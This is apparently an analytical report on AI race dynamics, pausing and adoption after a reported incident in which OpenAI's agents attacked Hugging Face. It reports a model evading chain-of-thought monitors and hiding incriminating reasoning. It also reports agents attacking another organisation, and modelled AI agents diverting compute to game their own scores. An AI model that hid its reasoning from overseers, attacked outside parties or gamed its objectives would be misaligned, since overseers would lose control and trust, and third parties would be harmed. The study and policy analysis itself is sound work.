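One of the main safeguards, which OpenAI had just made a larger part of its defence, has also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. The evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

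The outside investigation of the July attack raised another doubt about monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had to use AI models to help read the enormous records of what OpenAI's agents had done. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said the models' summaries often missed important details or were wrong. Live monitoring may work better than this experience suggests, because spotting one suspicious action is easier than reconstructing the work of hundreds of agents. The investigators could not settle such questions because OpenAI gave them six days in its offices, limited them to one part of the incident and did not let them use the model mainly responsible.

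In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, with safeguards and training for good behaviour contributing less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Pauses don't fix the weakness they identified, since they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

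If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, a pause protects people only until the company trains a more capable model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The company had also discovered that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had contained an unnoticed gap for eleven months.

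The review was fairly brief and covered the models Anthropic had in July, so it can't show whether the safeguards added that summer worked. It also relied entirely on what Anthropic wrote, although Jurkovic and colleagues saw a private version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

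Outsiders now have a better chance of checking. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove confidential information. It took this step nearly three months after the July incidents, when its training had largely resumed, and the arrangement may last longer than the pause.

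## Why competition can keep developers from slowing down

A developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals share in any reduction in the risk of catastrophe. So two frightened developers could both want a slower pace and still continue at full speed. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Whether AI developers are in one depends on how much they lose by coming second and how much safer everyone becomes when one of them slows down.

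### A race between two developers

Suppose that two developers are competing for a prize worth 100, and that each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast developer wins 90% of the time. Each fast developer also adds a probability *r* of a disaster that costs both of them 100. Adding the two risks for simplicity, the probability of disaster is 2*r* when both are fast. One developer's expected payoff is then:

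| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 10 − 100*r* |
| Developer is fast | 90 − 100*r* | 50 − 200*r* |

Whatever the rival does, going fast adds 40 to the developer's expected winnings and 100*r* to its expected losses, so going fast is the better choice whenever *r* is below 0.4. But if both go fast, neither gains an advantage, and each expects 50 − 200*r* instead of the 50 it would expect if both were careful.

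Now suppose that a warning shot raises both developers' estimate of *r* from 0.05 to 0.3.

| | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast, one careful | 85 for the fast one, 5 for the careful one | 60 for the fast one, −20 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 40 each | −10 each |

Both developers still go fast, although they now expect to lose by doing so. If only one became careful, its expected payoff would fall from −10 to −20.

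The alarm does make an agreement more attractive. Before the alarm, each developer would have gained 10 from an agreement to be careful, and a developer that broke it would have gained another 35. After it, each developer would gain 60 from the agreement, and breaking it would add only 10. Frightened developers therefore have good reason to call for a joint slowdown while they continue to race.

A bigger alarm could also change their behaviour. If *r* is above 0.4, a developer with a careful rival prefers to be careful too. But stopping a race that has already begun is harder than the table suggests, because the table adds the two developers' risks and so double-counts the cases where both cause a disaster. The exact probability of at least one disaster is 2*r* − *r*². Using that figure, a developer with a fast rival does better by going fast too, whatever the value of *r*. A developer that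 expects its rival to cause a disaster anyway has less to lose by adding to the danger.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategies succeed. Skipping safety work lets a developer move *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses its gains. When a large prize is close, everyone does better with safe development if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe development becomes the norm only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. In the range between them, called the dilemma zone, safe development would be better for everyone but does not become the norm.

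Developers in such a race respond very unevenly to increases in *p*. An alarm that raised it from 40% to 70% would barely change which strategy prevails, but a further rise to 80% would make caution the norm. When the prize is far off, ordinary earnings along the way matter more than winning, and careful strategies do well over a much wider range of risks.

### The "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance researcher, reached a bleaker conclusion in a paper of December 2025 that he revised the following May. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considered a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. In the simplest version, the winner takes everything, and the two sides expect:

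deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *π* is the probability that it is safe, *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do to each side, and *I* is the cost of deploying. The expected harm from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

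For example, let *V* be 40, *π* be 80% and *I* be 20.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | −20 | 12 |
| 500 | −88 | −100 | 12 |

A fivefold rise in *D* makes both options much worse but doesn't change the choice between them. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values of *V* for which a developer deploys to beat its rival, even though it expects a loss from deploying. With these numbers, the range runs from 25 to 50 when *D* is 100, and from 25 to 150 when *D* is 500.

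Tan contrasted this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting offers no such protection, because the rival's system could destroy both sides.

A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own methods are safer. Suppose a developer puts its chance of producing a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 70%. The advantage of deploying first is then 22 when *D* is 100 and 62 when *D* is 500. The more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to deploy before a rival it considers less careful, so both companies will hurry if both think this way.

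### When an alarm could still slow the race

Tan's result depends heavily on the winner taking everything. If the two sides shared the value of AGI equally, neither would gain by deploying first. Partial sharing also reduces the incentive to hurry. In the two-developer example, if the winner keeps 70 of the prize and the loser gets 30, going fast gains only 16 instead of 40. Going fast is then no longer worthwhile once *r* passes 0.16, so the alarm that raised *r* to 0.3 would make both developers careful.

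In 2026, the AI market appeared to have room for more than one successful developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each sold to more than 40% of the businesses in Ramp's payment data, and most of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic. But developers may expect a winner-takes-all contest once AI can do most AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Their behaviour depends on what they expect to win, which market shares do not show.

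Tan's model also assumes that one side gains no safety by waiting. *π* can rise as safety research continues, but the choice is between deploying now and letting the rival deploy now. This assumption is most realistic when the race is close, because a leader that is a year ahead could test for several months and still finish first.

Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but it might instead show how likely one is. If an incident convinced both developers that *π* was 40% instead of 80%, the expected prize in the example would fall from 32 to 16, less than the cost of deploying, and both would wait. With a much larger prize, such as *V* = 200, deploying first would still have an expected net gain of 60 even at 40%.

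A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected cost of unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference between this finding and his own to timing, since the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins and his describes a race already under way. The two-developer example supports this explanation. With *r* above 0.4 and the exact probability of disaster, neither developer would switch if both were already careful or both were already fast.

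Tan's claim is about the effect of alarm alone. He accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to impose liability or companies to share their winnings.

### Investors who ignore the common risk

The same problem can arise among thousands of firms that are not racing for a single prize. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) modelled an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents' objective is partly their firm's profit and partly a score of their own, such as passing a test without doing the work it was meant to measure. They can divert capacity to raise that score, and the firms' owners cannot directly stop them.

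Falling wages limit this misuse. As agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Because the agents put some weight on profit, this gives them a stronger reason to return to useful work.

However, Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. Such a disaster would reduce the firms' profits but not the agents' scores, so the risk of one makes useful work less attractive to the agents, and prices do less to limit diversion.

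Each investor is too small to affect the danger noticeably, so together they make it worse. If the owner of one ten-thousandth of an economy's AI capacity scrapped half of that holding, the total would fall by only 0.005%. Investors consider the common risk when they value their own shares, as a homeowner near a river considers floods, but they treat its probability as fixed. In one illustration, they install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for society. A frontier developer is much larger and can see that its choices affect the risk, but it still has no selfish reason to count the losses of others.

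Pinter also illustrates what happens after a disaster, using a shared loss that destroys 20% of income. AI capacity falls by 20% in the next period, and the probability of another loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%, partly because useful capacity is scarce and agents divert less of it. If no further disaster occurs, investors gradually rebuild, and the risk climbs back.

In this version of the model, households save a constant share of their income, so they invest less after the disaster only because it made them poorer. They already knew the odds, so they learn nothing from it and become no more cautious. A fall in AI investment after a real accident would therefore be weak evidence of restraint, unless it was larger than investors' losses could explain.

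All these numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for a real economy. Cutting investment also doesn't always help. In a version with two industries, expanding AI in one could make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, drawing that industry's agents back to useful work and reducing total misuse. In the single-industry model, a more dependable improvement was for all firms to move a little money from extra capacity to checking what their agents did.

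### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Employees of rival developers asked for help with this coordination problem in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They asked the US government for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

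The letter's signatories asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for not acting alone, which is much the same reason as in the two-developer example. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow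 development.

In the example, alarm makes an agreement much more valuable before it changes what either developer does alone. The letter fits that pattern, but signing it required little sacrifice, and a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down or only want its competitors to. The July incident was also not the only cause, since Axios dates Anthropic's call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism to 4 June, more than six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

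The main objection to an American slowdown was that it would give China the lead, since China's freely downloadable models were catching up. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would do little to slow Chinese developers. The money at stake also made restraint harder. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

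On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Once developers had reached a milestone, they would set the next limit.

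Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expected new and possibly transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2. He did not know what those abilities would be, which is one argument for using a general measure rather than a list of specific dangers.

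Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported continued work on smarter AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

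Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures a model after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds later. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

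Kaplan argued that developers could also cheat by adjusting their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. A company that obeyed the limit might still move the risk to another stage of training by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considered more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks had contributed to some of the recent incidents.

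Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.4, its average loss per token is 0.7 when the word is split into two tokens and about 0.47 when it is split into three, although the model predicts the word no better. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" besides perplexity. Kaplan suggested tracking each finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

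These problems matter because an agreement changes behaviour only if developers trust each other to keep it. In the two-developer example, a developer still gains 10 by cheating after the alarm. A modest penalty would deter this, but only if others could detect the cheating. A company that can easily disguise its progress would face no penalty.

However, better monitoring could also intensify a race. Tan argued that reliable information about rivals would calm the race while every developer was far from winning, but could speed it up once a lagging developer learned that its rival was about to win. Limits would therefore be easier to establish before any developer is close to winning.

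### Developers that held back alone

Some companies have slowed down without waiting for an agreement. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reported that on 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its newest model to make sure the model met the company's safety standards. Anthropic also began a trial in which, after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait prevents the fastest version of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor immediately. Amodei wants governments to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

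Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had earlier delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. That delay and OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face incident count against the strongest conclusion drawn from race models, that competition leaves a rational developer no choice but to hurry.

The known pauses are easier to reconcile with a weaker claim, that competition rules out restraint that would set a developer back a lot but still allows restraint that would set it back a little. In the two-developer example, being careful lowers a developer's expected winnings by 40. If a short delay instead reduced its chance of winning from 50% to 47%, its expected winnings would fall by only 3, and the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of disaster by more than 3 percentage points. Most of the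 known pauses lasted weeks. The six-month delay to Claude was longer, but Anthropic had no product on sale at the time, so it had no customers to lose.

Restraint may also bring rewards that the models leave out. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts a safer practice and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. If a careful developer's good reputation reduced a fast rival's chance of beating it from 90% to 75%, going fast would stop being the better choice at an *r* of 0.25, and the alarm in the example would be enough to make both developers careful.

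Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good bargain. He argues that by competing at the frontier to gain influence, Anthropic also pushes others to go faster, and that it could encourage good practice from second place. He adds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing. InfoQ quoted harsher commenters, who suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of using fear to avoid competing with Google, freely downloadable models and China.

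The models also assume that developers care only about themselves. When *r* is 0.3 and the rival is fast, a developer that becomes careful loses 10 but halves the probability of disaster from 60% to 30%. If outsiders would lose 10,000 in a disaster, their expected loss falls by 3,000. A developer that gave outsiders' losses just 1% of the weight it gave its own would value that reduction at 30, more than the 10 it loses, so it would slow down even if its rival stayed fast.

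The same concern can also make a developer speed up if it believes its rivals are more dangerous. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk. But Mowshowitz quotes Amodei denying that the Race to the Top is an attempt to beat less careful developers to powerful AI.

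## How expectations change the decision to adopt or wait

An AI developer's pace depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Businesses and individuals deciding whether to use an AI system also act on expectations, and a warning shot can change several of these at once. A change in any of the four most important can make adoption more or less likely.

| Expectation | Usual effect | When the effect reverses |
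|---|---|---|
| AI will prove more dangerous | People adopt less | They think the harm will come whatever they do |
| A safer version is coming | People wait for it | Systems already in use will get the same fix |
| Regulation is coming | People wait to see the rules | Early adopters can keep what they have, or clear rules remove a doubt |
| Others will adopt | People adopt to keep up | The others' experience will reveal the faults |

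### The value of waiting

Suppose that an AI system would earn a company 10 in each of the next two years. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause harm of 60 a year. The company can't remove the system once it is installed, but outside tests will show by the end of the first year whether the flaw exists. The expected results are:

adopting now: 2 × (10 − 0.1 × 60) = 8

waiting a year: 0.9 × 10 = 9

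Adopting now is profitable on average, but waiting is better. By waiting, the company gives up an expected gain of 4 in the first year but avoids a 10% chance of losing 50 in the second, an expected loss of 5. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

Waiting has this value only if the company learns something from it and could not easily reverse adoption. Without the tests, a year's delay would cut its expected gain from 8 to 4. If it could remove a flawed system after the first year, it would do better to start immediately.

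| Chance of a flaw | Adopt now, cannot remove | Adopt now, can remove | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 16.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 20% | −4 | 6 | 8 |

An alarm that raised the perceived chance from 5% to 10% would therefore make the company wait only if it could not undo the decision.

The example so far counts all the harm. If the company bears only 20 of the 60 and other people bear the rest, it will wait only when the chance of a flaw exceeds 33%, although waiting is better for society whenever the chance exceeds 9%. Between those figures, the company can adopt too early even if it understands the danger perfectly.

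### Why slow adoption might be best

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back.

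People in the model learn simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming. If *μ* is the believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, the belief changes at the rate

−*λ* · *μ* · (1 − *μ*).

In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so a disaster that is on its way takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%. A warning shot that pushed *μ* back to 20% would cancel the effect of those 20 years.

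The best plan in this model is to adopt the new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do least harm, then speed up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half of the adopting industries could not switch back, and that a disaster would cost each industry one to five times its output. With the old technology improving by 2% a year, full adoption would take about 40 years if the new one improved by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improved by 3.8%.

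In the model, faster improvement can justify slower adoption for two reasons. More capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and faster improvement puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay now loses a smaller share of them. But when the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Private firms in the model adopt too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. The figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true chance of a disaster or how many industries could switch back.

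### When using AI reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about harms equally fast however little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaced this with learning by use, in which people discover a harm only if they adopt AI, and more adoption makes discovery more likely.

This can give even a cautious company a reason to start using a system. Suppose that the chance of a flaw in the earlier example is 20%, the company can remove the system, and a year of use is the only way to find the flaw. The company expects to lose 2 in the first year, but it has an 80% chance of finding the system safe and earning 10 in the second year, so its total expected gain is 6. If it didn't adopt the system, it would gain nothing and learn nothing. Adoption is worthwhile until the chance of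 a flaw reaches about 29%, compared with 17% if the company learned nothing from use.

If adoption is irreversible, a small start may be best. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 18%, and the chance of discovering an existing flaw in the first year equals the share of the company's work that the system does. Using the system for all the work gives an expected loss of 1.6 over the two years. Using it for 45% of the work in the first year, and for all of it in the second if no flaw appears, gives an expected gain of about 1.1.

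Gans compared the two kinds of learning with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt faster | Slower if AI already looks worthwhile, possibly faster if it doesn't |
| By waiting | No change | Slower if AI already looks worthwhile, no change if it doesn't |

Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is smaller than it first appears. Both analyses favour caution when AI looks worthwhile but people can't undo its adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something. The main question is which harms can be seen without widespread use. A laboratory can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but Gans points out that laboratory tests may miss changes in how people behave. For example, students might lose motivation when AI first makes their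 work harder to assess, but later benefit from personal tutoring.

Learning by use suits harms that are small, quick to appear and easy to reverse, such as an AI office assistant misfiling documents. It suits catastrophic risks poorly, because people might discover the risk only when the catastrophe happens. A developer also cannot undo the release of a model that anyone can download, whatever it learns afterwards. Gans does not recommend unlimited experiments, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* proposes more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them.

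### Harms that take both use and time to appear

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a developer can expand a technology but can't shrink it again, and learns more as the technology spreads and as time passes. New evidence can change the meaning of old evidence, and some side effects appear only after enough time, however many people use the technology. For example, observing a million people use a chatbot companion for one day would reveal little about what ten years of use does to a child.

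Koh and Sanguanmoo found that when a regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or exactly what it wants, the safest policy is an adaptive speed limit. The limit caps how far the developer can expand in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The developer can always go more slowly. In the model, it has less to lose from harm than society does, or more to gain from success, so if it holds back, it probably has a reason that society would share. Its restraint never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had controlled the pace directly with its own information.

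The result supports the idea that developers will be cautious voluntarily, but it does not show that they will be cautious enough without a limit. The model leaves out rivals, so it can't show what happens when a developer slows down and loses the market to a less careful one. The basic model also omits another possible benefit of delay, which is time to develop safeguards.

### Testing on a few people first

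A developer can release a product to a small group first to learn from its use while limiting the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that can test an AI system this way and then release it widely or withdraw it.

In their model, the probability that a test on *m* people produces useful information is

(*m* / *k*)^*a*,

where *k* is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning something, and *a* is less than 1. If *k* is 10,000 and *a* is 0.5, a test on 2,500 people has a 50% chance of being informative. A test on only 100 people still has a 10% chance, so the first few testers are the most valuable.

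In a 2025 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues worked out when a developer would run such a test without being ordered to. The developer releases the system to everyone immediately if the price users will pay exceeds the external harm it expects to suffer itself per user. If the expected harm is greater, it runs a limited test at a loss to learn whether a full release would be worthwhile. An alarm that raises the harm a developer expects to suffer itself can therefore lead it to run a limited test instead of releasing the system to everyone.

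Public fear has a more limited effect in this model. Users will pay less for a product they think will harm them personally, which gives the developer a reason to test it. But they will pay the same as before if they think it will harm society, because refusing to buy would hardly change what everyone else does. The model also assumes that developers are more optimistic about the danger than the public, so they sometimes release a system that society would want them to test first.

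Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview as evidence that companies run such tests voluntarily. The example is reasonable, but Anthropic also wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals. Limited tests can cause harm too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Waiting for a safer version

In an epidemic, expecting a vaccine can make people more careful today. Suppose someone would lose 60 units of well-being by catching a disease and 10 units for each month of reduced social life spent avoiding it, and that anyone who stops being careful will soon catch it. If a vaccine is three months away, staying careful means losing 30 units, which is better than catching the disease. If it is a year away, staying careful means losing 120, so the person does better to give up. *Great Expectations* (Makris and Toxvaerd, 2020) analyses social distancing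 in anticipation of new medicines, and *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (2023) covers the case in which nobody knows when the vaccine will come.

Expecting a treatment can have the opposite effect, making people less cautious. If they expect a cure that will help those already infected, they fear the disease less and have less reason to avoid it. Similarly, people in the United States became less careful about HIV after effective drugs arrived.

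Expecting AI safety to improve could lead a company either to wait or to adopt now. If the company must buy a new product to get better protection, it has a reason to wait for that product. If its supplier will update the existing system for every customer, the company will get the improvement even if it adopts now, so it has a reason to wait only if damage done before the update would be hard to repair, as with leaked medical records. A vague promise of safer AI within ten years would justify little delay, since the company would go without the system's benefits while it waited.

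### When more fear leads to less caution

People who greatly overestimate a danger may take fewer precautions than people who see it as moderate. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, tested this in Malawi by telling randomly chosen people the true average risk of HIV transmission, which was low. Sexual activity rose slightly on average, as one would expect after reassuring news. But it fell sharply among those who had thought the risk was very high, especially those who had been most sexually active.

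Kerwin's explanation is that people with such beliefs think they probably have the virus already, so one more risk hardly matters. Suppose that someone believes each unprotected encounter with an infected partner carries a risk *q*. The tenth encounter can infect them only if the first nine did not, so it adds

*q* · (1 − *q*)⁹

to their overall chance of infection. If *q* is 5%, the tenth encounter adds about 3.2 percentage points, and if *q* is 10%, it adds 3.9. But if *q* is 50%, it adds only 0.1 points, because the person is almost certain to have caught the virus already.

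An earlier version, Kerwin (2018), estimated that a 1% rise in perceived risk reduced risky behaviour by 2.3% among people with the lowest risk beliefs but increased it by 2.9% among those with the highest. An average can hide this difference. In an article for the World Bank, Kerwin noted that Malawians used condoms in only 12% of sex acts although over one in ten people had HIV, and suggested that fatalistic people were offsetting the caution of others.

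Fatalism can also affect people who know they are healthy. Being careful might cut someone's chance of catching a disease by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 10%. But if they think the disease is so infectious that care cuts the chance by only 9 points, from 99% to 90%, they may not bother.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argued that the threat of human extinction weakens precaution in a different way, by making people more impatient. A person who might die young can still value the future because their children will live in it, but extinction would leave nobody to benefit. The more likely extinction seems, the less reason people have to give up anything today for the sake of later years, even to prevent extinction.

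In the company example, with a 10% chance of a permanent flaw, waiting was worth 9 and adopting 8. If a separate catastrophe might also wipe out everything in the second year, adopting now becomes better once the probability of that catastrophe exceeds 20%, because the company expects less benefit from the year it is waiting for.

This seems to conflict with Charles Jones's model, in which a greater risk of extinction justified more spending to prevent it. A greater danger makes a measure more valuable if it removes most of the danger, but less valuable if it leaves most of it in place. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the number of years humanity can expect to survive is one divided by that risk. Cutting the yearly risk from 20% to 10% therefore adds five expected years, while cutting it from 90% to 80% adds less than two months. The paradox is thus most convincing when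 people think extinction is likely even with strong precautions.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that their theory helps explain why humanity spends too little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI disasters. But other explanations fit the same facts, including the simple one that each person or country hopes others will pay.

### What managers planned when they read about AI rules

A warning shot can also change behaviour by making people expect regulation. Managers who think AI is safe might still delay adopting it because they fear the rules. Gans cites evidence that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Expected rules can instead make firms adopt sooner if systems already in place will be exempt. However, American shoppers did not rush to the shops in the week before stay-at-home orders.

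Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of regulation with a randomised experiment in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. The detailed results come from the working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). In August 2019 the researchers surveyed 1,245 American managers at healthcare, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees.

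The managers read a short text about AI and then answered questions about their plans for the following year. About a fifth of them read a text that mentioned AI's safety, privacy and bias problems but no regulation. Each of the other groups read about one kind of law or regulator. The differences between the groups therefore measure the effect of thinking about rules, beyond that of a general reminder of the risks.

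On average, managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes and to spend 14.6% of their AI budget on strategy. These were the changes compared with the group that read nothing about regulation:

| What managers read about | Planned AI processes | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed general law on AI | −0.55 (16%) | +3.0 points |
| Existing laws that apply to AI | −0.62 (18%) | +2.7 points |
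| A data privacy law | −0.44 (13%) | +0.4 points |
| Their own industry's regulator | −0.39 (11%) | +2.2 points |

The last figure for planned processes could easily be due to chance, and so could the 0.4-point rise for the privacy law. Even for the 16% fall, the data are consistent with anything from about 1% to 31%. The fall in adoption came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million. Managers in transport did not cut their plans, perhaps because the text about their regulator described it as removing barriers to driverless cars.

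All four texts made managers rate safety as more important, but the experiment did not measure safety spending. The budget question covered AI strategy, research, hiring, training, software and computing, with no separate category for safety. The published version describes strategy spending as including ethical issues, but the survey defined it as strategy that fitted the company's overall business plans. For a firm with an AI budget of $100,000, a 3-percentage-point increase in the strategy share would be $3,000, and some of that might go to lawyers. Much of the money came from staff training, and cutting training could make AI use less safe.

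The biggest limitation is that the experiment measured intentions, as Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledged. Managers spent about seven minutes on the survey and gave up nothing by promising to use less AI. They also answered three years before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was less useful and easier to postpone. Reminding them of laws already in force had about the same effect as describing a new one. The experiment may therefore have changed what they were thinking about more than what they expected, and such an effect could disappear within days.

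*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, found that staff who work on AI ethics and safety often cite current and expected laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, to persuade their employers to fund the work. This succeeds most easily in companies that already have strong legal departments. The review does not show how much extra money the argument brings in.

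The bills that followed the Hugging Face incident would mainly restrict developers, so business customers had little reason to expect new rules on their own use of AI. That may partly explain why the incident did not visibly slow adoption.

### Letting others go first

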